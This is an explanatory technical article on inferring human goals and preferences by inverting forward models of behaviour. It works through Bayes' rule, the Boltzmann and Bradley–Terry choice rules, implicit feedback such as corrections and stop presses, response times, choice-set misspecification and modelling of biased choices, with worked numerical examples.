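# Inferring what people want by inverting a model of how they behave

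## How a goal can be inferred by running a model of a person backwards

Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have arrived at much the same method for inferring what a person wants from what the person does. For each goal they consider possible, they write down how a person with that goal would probably act. Then they observe the person and use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to find which goal best accounts for the behaviour. The method's names include inverse reinforcement learning, inverse planning and inverse decision-making. Economists have used it to forecast how many people will take public transport, and engineers use it to teach robots from demonstrations.

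*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) illustrates the reasoning with a boxed lunch. Alice orders a box that contains an eggplant sandwich. If no other box had eggplant in it, an observer may conclude that she is fond of eggplant. If hers was also the only box with a cookie, perhaps she wanted the cookie and put up with the sandwich. Her order is the same in both cases, but the boxes she passed over are different. To learn from that difference, the observer needs at least a rough idea of how people's tastes affect what they order.

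### What goes into the model

A signal is anything observable about a person that depends on what they want, believe or notice, such as a choice, a correction, a pause before answering, a gesture or a recording of brain activity. The human state is the hidden part of the person that the signal depends on, including their goals, beliefs, attention and limits. A forward model of the person gives the probability of each signal for a given human state and circumstances. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) uses the term in this sense. Its forward models predict behaviour from assumptions about beliefs, goals and desires, and its inverse models infer beliefs, goals and desires from actions.

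To calculate with goals, researchers represent each one as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for the person. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. When the signals are actions, a forward model gives one policy for each reward function the person might have.

Before any signal arrives, the machine holds a prior, its starting probabilities over the possible goals. Afterwards it holds a posterior, the same probabilities revised. Bayes' rule for goals leads from one to the other:

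P(goal | signal) = P(signal | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(signal)

The vertical bar means "given". The forward model supplies P(signal | goal), and the prior supplies P(goal). The divisor is the probability of the signal averaged over all goals, weighted by their priors. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Each term also depends on the circumstances, such as whether a wall is in the way, which the formula omits for brevity. Researchers call this inference from signal to goal "inverting the forward model".

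As written, the rule treats the goal as the only unknown. If the person's beliefs are also unknown, the machine applies the rule to each combination of goal and beliefs, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that share a goal.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

In the simplest forward model, the person always picks the best option. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and computer-science work, explain that this fails because people in the same observed situation make different choices, which a model of perfect optimisers cannot account for. If a person takes a single step off the best path to a goal, the model gives that step probability zero under that goal. Bayes' rule multiplies by that zero, so the goal stays ruled out however strongly later steps point to it.

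Most researchers therefore use a softer rule, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment. It bears the name of the physicist Boltzmann, because the same formula appears in statistical mechanics:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

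The sum runs over the choice set, which is everything the person could have chosen. The exponential function turns any reward into a positive number, so no option has probability zero. It also makes the relative probabilities of two options depend only on the difference between their rewards. If one option's reward is d higher than another's, the person is exp(β × d) times as likely to pick it.

The rationality coefficient β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, whatever the rewards. As β grows, the person comes closer to picking the best option every time. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so a value such as β = 1 can be interpreted only once the unit of reward is fixed.

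When a person acts over many steps, the rule uses the sum of an action's immediate reward and the later rewards the person can expect from it, because an action such as a step towards a door is worth little in itself.

Researchers disagree about where the randomness comes from. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust set out, each option has a reward that the observer can model and a further amount that only the person sees. The person adds the two and picks the highest total without error. If the hidden amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the observer's probabilities exactly match the Boltzmann rule, with β equal to one divided by the spread of the hidden amounts. The first Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, instead treats departures from the best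 option as mistakes. For a single choice the two accounts give identical probabilities, but they have quite different implications for a machine that is supposed to help. The machine should leave the choice alone if hidden reasons explain why someone took the apparently worse option, but it might reasonably correct the choice if the person made a mistake.

### Two goals, one step at a time

Suppose a person is crossing a hall towards door A or door B, and a machine has to open the door they are heading for. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. At every moment the person can step left or right. A left step is worth 1 more than a right step under goal A and 1 less under goal B, and β is 1.

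The person steps left. Under goal A the probability of that step is exp(1) ÷ (exp(1) + exp(0)), or 2.72 ÷ 3.72, which is 0.73. Under goal B it is 0.27. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | left) = (0.73 × 0.5) ÷ (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

For a second left step the machine starts from 0.73 instead of 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.88.

Each left step multiplies the odds in favour of door A by exp(1), about 2.72, so two left steps raise them from 1 to 2.72 and then to 7.39. A right step divides the odds by the same number, so one step each way returns the machine to its starting estimate. The prior continues to affect the estimate. If the machine had started with a probability of only 0.2 for door A, two left steps would have raised it to 0.65.

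The result also depends on the β that the machine assumes, as the posterior for door A shows:

| Assumed β | After one left step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

If a machine assumes β = 2 for a person whose β is 0.5, it will assign 98% probability to a goal after two steps, when the correct probability is 73%. The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent given the goal. If the person went left twice to avoid the same wet patch on the floor, the machine will treat one cause as two independent pieces of evidence about the goal.

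Some choices reveal much more than others. Jern and colleagues asked people to judge how strongly various choices suggested a liking for a certain candy, X. In one case the chooser took a single piece of X and left a bundle of four other candies. In another the chooser took a bundle of X and three other candies and left a single other candy. As an illustration, let β be 1, let every other candy be worth 1, and let X be worth either 1 or 5 with equal prior probability. Someone who values X at 5 takes the lone X with probability 0.73, and someone who values it at 1 does so with probability 0.05, so the posterior for the strong liking is 0.94. Almost anyone would take the bundle with X, whatever they thought of X (the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.95), so after that choice the posterior is only 0.51. The participants' judgments followed the same pattern, and they ranked the lone X as the strongest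 evidence among 47 choices.

### The same rule in the training of language models

With two options, the Boltzmann rule is a formula that developers use to train language models on human comparisons. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score. If the scores are r(x) and r(y) and β is 1, the rule becomes

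P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) ÷ (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x)) gives the second form. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry rule. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, for the same reason that the left step had probability 0.73 under goal A. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula.

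So reward-model training also inverts a model of a person. Developers usually leave that model implicit in the training objective, and it is rarely discussed as a claim about human beings. It makes the fairly strong assumption that all labellers share one set of scores, and that how often they choose the lower-scored option depends only on the gap between the two scores. If length or a confident tone sways labellers, the formula can represent that influence only in the scores themselves.

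Pooling people's choices also makes disagreement between people look the same as indecision within one person. If 60% of labellers firmly prefer answer x and 40% just as firmly prefer y, the best-fitting gap in scores is the logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, about 0.41. The gap would be the same for a single person who wavered between the answers and chose x six times in ten. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to pooling on these grounds, arguing that it overlooks how plural and contested human values are.

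Inferring one person's goal while working with them differs from training a conventional reward model, even though the formula may be identical. Training produces one fixed scoring function for everybody. At run time, the system keeps a posterior over what this person wants now, updates it with every signal, and can still be uncertain when it has to act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this situation as a two-player game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is.

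A reward function pooled across many people works well for some purposes. Rawat and Rust report that researchers using Google Maps data fitted one route-preference function, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Drivers probably agree about routes much more than people agree about what makes a good answer to a moral question, so a shared function misrepresents individual drivers less.

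### Three origins

The oldest of the three lines of work comes from economics. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden developed a method for analysing how people choose among a limited number of alternatives. It helped to predict the use of public transport, according to the Nobel Prize's page *Daniel L. McFadden*. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he had drawn on the psychologists and economists Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. In 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's models from single choices to sequences of choices in which each decision affects the next.

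Economists wanted to estimate preferences, and not only forecast behaviour, so that they could predict how people would respond to conditions not yet observed. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so Danish records show little of what buyers would do under a lower tax. In a 2022 study described by Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners wanted under the existing tax, then calculated how people with those wants would respond to other tax rates. A rule that only copied past behaviour would have had no basis for those predictions. Machines have the same reason to infer what a person wants, because they also have to act in situations that the person has never demonstrated.

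Computer scientists came to the problem from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to supply the reward function, and nobody knows quite how to write one for a task like clearing a table. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a difficulty that any later method has to face. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that inverse reinforcement learning covers long sequences of decisions, while most work on eliciting preferences deals with single ones. Rawat and Rust find that a later form of inverse reinforcement learning, based on maximum entropy, is mathematically almost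 the same as Rust's economic models.

*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed that people reason this way about one another, and *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested the idea quantitatively. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked destinations, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each destination was. In some mazes a wall had a gap in it. When the dot went around such a wall, participants thought B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The same detour affected their ratings much less when the wall had no gap.

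Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with several models. All used the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule but allowed different goals. A model in which the dot's goal could change along the way correlated 0.97 with people's ratings, and a model with one fixed goal correlated 0.82. A simple heuristic, that the dot is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96, so the overall figures are weak evidence that people do anything as elaborate as inverse planning. Better evidence comes from trials in which the last few moves fitted A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B when the dot had earlier ignored the gap, whereas the heuristic, which ignores the earlier path, gave the two about equal ratings. In a second experiment, participants saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The fixed-goal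 model's correlation fell to 0.57, compared with 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.91 for the heuristic.

The fixed-goal model did badly because it could treat a change of mind only as noise. In the first experiment it therefore fitted best with a β of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model with changing goals. It still produced a posterior for every path, as the better model did, and a machine relying on those probabilities could not have told from them that the model was a poor one. Even the correlation of 0.97 measures only agreement with onlookers' guesses about a dot that had no intentions. A machine that serves a real person has to meet a harder standard, which is to recover what that person intended.

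## Writing down how likely each signal is under each goal

A forward model has to give a probability for every signal the machine might receive. That was easy for a step left or right, because there were two options and each had a reward. It is harder when someone shoves a robot's arm aside or presses its stop button, because reward functions score what the robot does, and there is no obvious score for a shove or a button press.

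Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a recipe that covers these cases. They treat every signal as a choice, often an implicit one. The modeller supplies a choice set and a grounding function, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. Pressing stop stands for the robot halting where it is, and leaving the button alone stands for the robot carrying on. The Boltzmann rule then applies to the behaviours:

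P(option) = exp(β × reward of ψ(option)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward of ψ(option)) over the choice set

Here ψ is the grounding function. Some options stand for a range of behaviours. For example, the instruction "avoid the rug" covers every path that stays off the rug. For these options, the rule uses the average reward over the range.

### One mug and four signals

Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a full mug of coffee across a desk, and a laptop lies on the straight path. The person may want the mug delivered carefully, delivered quickly, or left where it is. Each goal gives a reward to each thing the robot might do:

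| Robot's behaviour | Careful delivery | Quick delivery | No delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight over the laptop | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Goes around the laptop | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Halts before the laptop | −1 | −3 | 0 |

If each goal starts with a probability of one third and β is 1, the posteriors (rounded) are as follows:

| Signal | What the person could have done | Careful | Quick | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
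| Prefers the route around, when shown both routes | Pick either route | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Pushes the arm onto the route around | Push or not | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Demonstrates the route around | Show any of the three behaviours | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Presses stop | Press or not | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Presses stop, when a push was also possible | Press, push or do neither | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.76 |

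In a comparison, the machine shows the person both options, and each option stands for itself. Both routes deliver the mug, so the answer reveals little about whether the person wants a delivery at all. A demonstration reveals more about this because the person could have shown the robot any behaviour, including leaving the mug alone, and chose to show a delivery. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A comparison between two paths that both reach the destination doesn't show whether the robot should go there, but a demonstration does.

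The grounding for a physical correction is less obvious, because the person moves the arm at only one moment. Jeon and colleagues ground a push in a complete new path that has the same start and end as the old one, passes through the point the person moved the arm to, and bends smoothly in between. The choice set is every push the person could have made. In the mug example I reduced this to one sideways push or no push, which makes the correction equivalent to the comparison.

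The stop button gives the person two options. Pressing it represents the robot's motion so far followed by standing still, and not pressing it represents the rest of the planned path. A press is therefore strong evidence against the goal of a quick delivery. It barely distinguishes between the other two goals, since either would give the person a reason to stop the arm. If the person could also have pushed the arm around the laptop but pressed stop instead, they probably did not want the mug moved.

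Jeon and colleagues call this last kind of evidence "meta-choice" because it comes from the person's choice of which type of feedback to give. In their simulations, a robot learned more when it considered the feedback the person could have given but did not. The benefit depended on the person choosing sensibly. When the simulated person picked a type of feedback at random but the robot assumed the choice was sensible, the robot's beliefs ended up far from the correct ones.

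The recipe also changes how a machine should interpret some signals whose meaning seems obvious. A robot can obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. A model accounts for this if it includes the instruction the person did not give. People also tend to reward or punish a robot for doing better or worse than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over what the robot did.

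### Why an exponential rule

Many rules would make better options more likely, and the exponential one needs a justification. Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many sets of probabilities fit that description. Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, because any other would build in a further assumption about the person. The problem is to

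maximise −Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to Σ p(c) r(c) = r_max − ε and Σ p(c) = 1

where p(c) is the probability of option c, r(c) is its reward and r_max is the best reward on offer. With a multiplier β for the first constraint and μ for the second, setting the derivative for each option to zero gives

−log p(c) − 1 + β r(c) + μ = 0

Log p(c) is therefore β r(c) plus a constant, so p(c) is proportional to exp(β r(c)), which is the Boltzmann rule. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. With two options worth 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.12 gives β = 2, 0.27 gives β = 1, and 0.5 gives β = 0.

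This supports the rule more strongly as a cautious assumption for an observer who knows very little than as a description of how people decide. If someone takes the first acceptable option, their choice depends on the order in which they see the options, which the Boltzmann rule ignores. The equivalence Jeon and colleagues claim between satisficing and the Boltzmann rule holds only if an average shortfall is all that describes the person.

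The main alternatives are economists' random-utility models, in which choices look random because part of each option's reward is hidden from the observer. Unlike the Boltzmann rule, these models allow the hidden parts to be correlated across options. For example, a commuter may be equally likely to drive or catch a red bus. If a blue bus is added that is otherwise identical, the Boltzmann rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the chance of driving falls from a half to a third just because the buses come in two colours. If the hidden part is the same for both buses, the chance of driving stays at a half.

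This matters for demonstrations because many possible paths are near-duplicates. Suppose there are a hundred slightly different ways around the laptop and one way straight over it. With the rewards in the mug example, the Boltzmann rule predicts that a person who wants a quick delivery will go around 97% of the time. The modeller can correct for near-duplicates by grouping similar paths or by adding a shared hidden amount to their rewards.

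### What the state of a room reveals

People also leave evidence of their goals without intending to. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that a robot usually starts work in a place where people have already been acting on their preferences. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been careful to walk around it.

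The robot did not see them do so. Its forward model therefore has to cover every past that could have led to the present state:

P(state | goal) = the sum of P(past | goal) over all pasts that end in that state

Suppose a person who does not care about the vase breaks it on 30% of crossings, and a person who does care breaks it on 2%. If both kinds of person are equally likely at the start, an intact vase after one crossing raises the probability that the person cares to 0.58. If the vase is still intact after five crossings, the probability is 0.84, and after ten it is 0.97. So the inference needs an estimate of how long people have been using the room, as well as a model of how they behave.

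Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with a simulated resident called Alice. The robot combined what it inferred from the room with an incomplete instruction, such as "go to the purple door", and avoided the vase without being told to. In another room, it saw two apples in a basket beside some trees and harvested apples without any instruction. In a third, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was still running, so the robot took the remaining battery to the train. Two rival methods that penalise changes to the environment did not do this when the instruction left out the train, because they penalised using the battery as a side effect.

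The method failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's known starting point and her destination. Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and walked through the vase. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase.

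If the robot assumed too little time had passed, it remained uncertain about what Alice wanted. If it assumed too much, it still learned what to avoid but underestimated her interest in apples, since someone who wanted them could have picked many more in that time.

In these tests the robot already knew how the world worked, and the researchers had chosen by hand which features of it could matter. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated bodies with continuous movement, where the possible pasts could not all be listed. The program starts from the observed state and works backwards, using one learned model to guess the last action and another to guess the state before it. It then simulates forwards from the past state it reaches, acting on its current estimate of the reward. If the backward run contains an intact vase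 and the forward run breaks it, the program raises its estimate of how much an intact vase is worth. It repeats these steps until the two runs agree.

The results varied by task. From one observed state of a balanced pendulum, the full method scored 303 out of 1,000, while a simpler method that only tries to keep the world looking like the observed state scored 6. For a simulated cheetah running backwards, the simpler method scored 12,443 and the full method 5,730, apparently because a single snapshot of a running body specifies running well enough that the past doesn't need to be reconstructed. The full method was much better at harder skills, such as moving along on one leg.

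Neither study used states that real people left behind. Lindner and colleagues point out that a messy room may mean only that its owner has been too busy to tidy it, and that most rooms reflect several people's goals at once. Shah and colleagues add that people value some things that no one arranged, such as oxygen in the air.

### What a slow choice adds

A choice also takes time, and people generally take longer when they find two options almost equally good. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains the choice and its timing together. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, apply it to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. For a choice between x and y, it works as follows:

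1. The person starts with a running total of evidence at zero.
2. The total drifts at a rate v, the reward of x minus the reward of y, while random noise pushes it up and down.
3. If the total reaches an upper boundary b, the person picks x. If it reaches −b first, the person picks y.
4. The time taken to reach a boundary is the response time.

A higher boundary describes a more careful person, who waits for more evidence and makes fewer mistakes. The model gives

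P(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2bv)) and average time = (b ÷ v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as bv grows. The first formula is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2b. The drift-diffusion model therefore offers another explanation of the rule, in which the randomness comes from noisy evidence during the decision. With b = 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Difference in reward, v | Probability of picking x | Average time |
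|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |

Once a preference is fairly strong, further choices reveal little about its strength. A person with v = 2 and a person with v = 4 will both nearly always pick x, but the second will take about half as long to decide.

For a single decision, the likelihood of picking x at time t is proportional to exp(bv − v²t ÷ 2). Suppose a machine is inferring whether a person's preference for x is strong (v = 2) or slight (v = 0.5), and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The choice of x alone raises the probability of a strong preference to 0.57. If the person answered after 0.3 units of time, the probability is 0.72, and if they took 1.5 units, it is 0.21. The slow answer is still evidence that the person prefers x, but it indicates that they would not lose much by getting y.

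Timing also helps with the disagreement between labellers described earlier, because firmly divided labellers will all respond quickly, whereas a single person who wavers will respond slowly. Taking timing into account can even change which option ranks higher. If 70% of labellers slightly prefer x (v = 0.5), 30% strongly prefer y (v = −2), and b = 1, then x wins 52% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on choices alone scores x higher. But the average v is −0.25, which favours y.

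Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover this average, even if each anonymous labeller answers only once. On simulated data and on records of people choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, their estimates matched those of a method given the true boundary. Estimates from choices alone stopped improving at a fixed error, however much data they used. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that try to learn a new person's rewards from examples in their input. It finds that choices alone cannot guarantee that such a model will adapt to every new person, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

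The proof assumes that all labellers have the same boundary. If some are more cautious, the method may wrongly infer indifference from their slowness. Time spent reading the options also complicates the inference. Echenique and colleagues describe adjustments for both problems.

Hesitation can also depend more on the person than on the options. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, studied 400 older adults who gave spoken directions through a supermarket as part of a test for cognitive impairment. Everyone had the same shopping task, so differences in their pauses could not come from differences in the goal. Kang and colleagues split the likelihood into one part for the route and another for pauses and amount of speech, and gave the second part separate settings for each person. A machine that infers preferences from timing probably needs to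 allow for each person's usual pace in a similar way.

### When the machine is wrong about the options

All of these likelihoods depend on the choice set, which the machine has to guess for most signals. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheap, plain one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it.

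Suppose the machine is inferring whether looks or price matters more to the shopper, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The flashy packet is worth 1 more than the plain one if looks matter more and 1 less if price does, and β is 2. If both packets were in view, the shopper would take the flashy one with probability 0.88 if looks matter more and 0.12 if price does. After the shopper takes it, the posterior for looks is 0.88. If only the flashy packet was in view, the shopper would have taken it either way, so the posterior stays at 0.5.

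Repetition makes the mistake worse. If the shopper overlooks the plain packet on three trips, a machine that assumes both packets were in view assigns a probability of 0.998 to looks mattering more. When it is unclear what the shopper saw, a machine can average over the possibilities. If it gives each choice set a probability of 0.5, its posterior probability that looks matter more is 0.63 after one trip.

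Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and simulated each class 24 times, using demonstrations in grid worlds with lava. The letter in the table shows whether the person's real choice set included the best option in either set. Regret is the reward the robot lost by not knowing the real choice set. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes leads to a better guess.

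| Class | Robot's assumed choice set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person did not have | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person did not have | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. In class B3 a few errors were disastrous, and the largest, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of the class's mean. The worst inferences occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes the person had. In one example, the person had only two poor paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter paths with less lava were also available, so it concluded that the person liked both lava and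 long journeys.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that average regret is zero if the person makes the same choice from either set and each mistake is exactly as likely as its reverse, in which the real and assumed sets swap places. In practice, mistakes are unlikely to balance this way. For example, a designer who assumes that shoppers see every shelf will make the same kind of error each time.

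They suggest that designers lean towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the harmful B3 errors less likely. The peanut example shows the limits of that advice. If the shopper cares more about price, the best option is the packet they never saw, which the machine's set wrongly includes. With only one packet in view, the shopper's choice is also the worst option in the machine's set, so the machine infers the opposite of the shopper's real preference. Including an option is safer when the person knew about it and rejected it than when they never noticed it.

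### Cost, noise and choice sets

The signals differ in what they ask of people and in how much the machine has to guess:

| Signal | Cost to the person | Main sources of noise | How well the machine knows the choice set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A little attention for each answer | Close calls and careless answers | Exactly, because it offers the options |
| Demonstration | High | Limited skill | Poorly, because it depends on what the person can do and thinks of doing |
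| Physical correction | Some effort, while the robot is moving | A heavy or awkward arm | Partly, because some pushes may be beyond the person |
| Stop | Very low | Panic and accidents | Well, if the person had no other way to intervene |
| State of a room | None | Chance, lack of time and other people | Poorly, because it depends on an unseen past |
| Response time | None beyond the choice itself | Reading, distraction and personal pace | As well as for the choice it accompanies |

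Comparisons are the safest signal when a mistake about the choice set would do serious harm, but each answer contains at most one bit of information. Demonstrations contain more. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most useful early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons more useful later, for settling finer distinctions. Response times are easy to add to comparisons. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments designed for other purposes often have time stamps from which researchers can recover response times. According to Echenique and colleagues, the standard datasets for training language models do not yet include them.

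A machine can combine different kinds of signal by multiplying their likelihoods, as it did for successive steps. This again assumes that the signals are independent. Each kind of signal needs its own β, which researchers have to estimate from people. In a simulated case study by Jeon and colleagues, a designer's rough reward function left a robot arm with many candidate rewards, which all worked in two training environments but led to different behaviour elsewhere. After the robot also received one improved path and one comparison, every remaining candidate gave the right behaviour in all four environments.

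Some signals are hard to model as rational choices. People don't choose their brain activity from a set of options, so a forward model for brain recordings has to come from data. Clicks and likes on social media are choices, but Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, argues that it is hard to model all of them as rational. In work on Twitter, she assumed rationality only for a rare and explicit signal, a request not to see an item, and used it to learn how the other signals relate to what users value.

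## Modelling false beliefs, limited planning and inconsistent choices

The Boltzmann rule models every mistake as random and independent of the others, but many real mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes daily, wishes they could quit and regrets smoking.

With two options, the Boltzmann rule never gives the worse one a probability above 0.5. If someone smokes on 27 days out of 30, the rule therefore fits best if they prefer smoking to abstaining. With β = 1, the estimated gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 27 ÷ 3, about 2.2. If the person would actually prefer to abstain, assuming their choices are noisier makes the error larger, because at β = 0.5 the gap has to be 4.4 to produce the same record.

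More data does not help either, because errors that lean one way add up instead of cancelling out as random errors do. Suppose the machine considers only two goals, one in which smoking is worth 1 more than abstaining and one in which it is worth 1 less. Even with β as low as 0.1, the month's record raises the probability of the first goal, which is false, from 0.5 to 0.92, and more observations of the same kind would raise it further.

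The remedy is to add a variable z to the human state that describes the source of the error:

P(signals | goal) = the sum over z of P(z) × P(signal 1 | goal, z) × P(signal 2 | goal, z) × …

The value of z stays the same across signals, so the machine multiplies the likelihoods for each value of z before it adds up the products. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior over goals and errors. In the smoker's case, z might be the strength of a craving.

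Researchers have proposed several candidates for z, but current work often omits z. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, still models human feedback with the plain Boltzmann rule.

### Temptation and ignorance

People often make a plan and abandon it when a temptation comes close. The standard explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value with delay according to

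present value = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k says how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 1, and a person is walking towards a doughnut worth 5 and a café meal worth 8 that lies two steps further on:

| Steps to doughnut and café | Doughnut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 | 8 ÷ 4 = 2.0 |

From a distance the person prefers the café, but they switch to preferring the doughnut when it is about 2.3 steps away. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal. It multiplies a reward by the same factor for every step of delay, so the ratio between the two values stays the same as the person approaches.

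To predict a whole walk, the modeller also has to decide what the person expects of themselves. Evans and colleagues use the recursion

value of an action, at delay d = its reward ÷ (1 + k × d) + the expected value of the next action, at delay d + 1

and put these values into the Boltzmann rule. A "naive" person assumes that their later self will weigh the options as they do now. They set off for the café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and end up with a doughnut. A "sophisticated" person predicts the later reversal correctly and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If there is no such route, they either go straight to the nearest doughnut shop or, if they value the café highly enough, walk past the temptation knowing that they will resist it.

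The naive walk is hard to explain without discounting. If we ignore the effort of walking, a person who doesn't discount heads for the café with some probability p and later turns into the doughnut shop with probability 1 − p. The probability of the whole walk is then p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 and reaches that only if the person is indifferent or choosing at random. For the naive discounter in the table, with β = 5, the two steps have probabilities 0.70 and 0.92, so the walk has probability 0.64.

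The model also shows which observations are worth collecting. Suppose we want to distinguish this person from one with the opposite tastes, who values the doughnut at 8 and the café at 5, and we give each a prior probability of 0.5. Both will nearly always buy a doughnut from one step away, so seeing ten such purchases raises the probability that the person prefers doughnuts only to 0.69. Seeing a single advance order for the café instead, at delays of 5 and 7, raises the probability that they prefer the café from 0.5 to 0.96.

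To account for ignorance, Evans and colleagues use a separate variable for the person's beliefs, represented as probabilities over possible states of the world, such as whether a noodle shop is open. The person updates these beliefs on seeing something relevant and chooses actions by their average value under those beliefs. This gives a second explanation for the long route to the café, that the person was heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. The model assigns a probability to each explanation, and to the possibility that the person was behaving erratically.

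Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen the walker choose the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the sophisticated one. In the second, participants lacked this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains these walks only if the two rewards fall within a narrow range. The café has to be attractive enough for the person to set out for it, but not so attractive that they would resist the doughnut.

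In the third experiment, 50 participants saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of participants chose that answer. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The agreement between the first model and the participants is weaker than it looks, because the reported 7-point margin of error includes an even split, and the share of people who give an answer is a different quantity from one observer's confidence in it. All three experiments compare the model with onlookers' opinions, since the walkers were invented and had no preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues say that further work needs a better standard.

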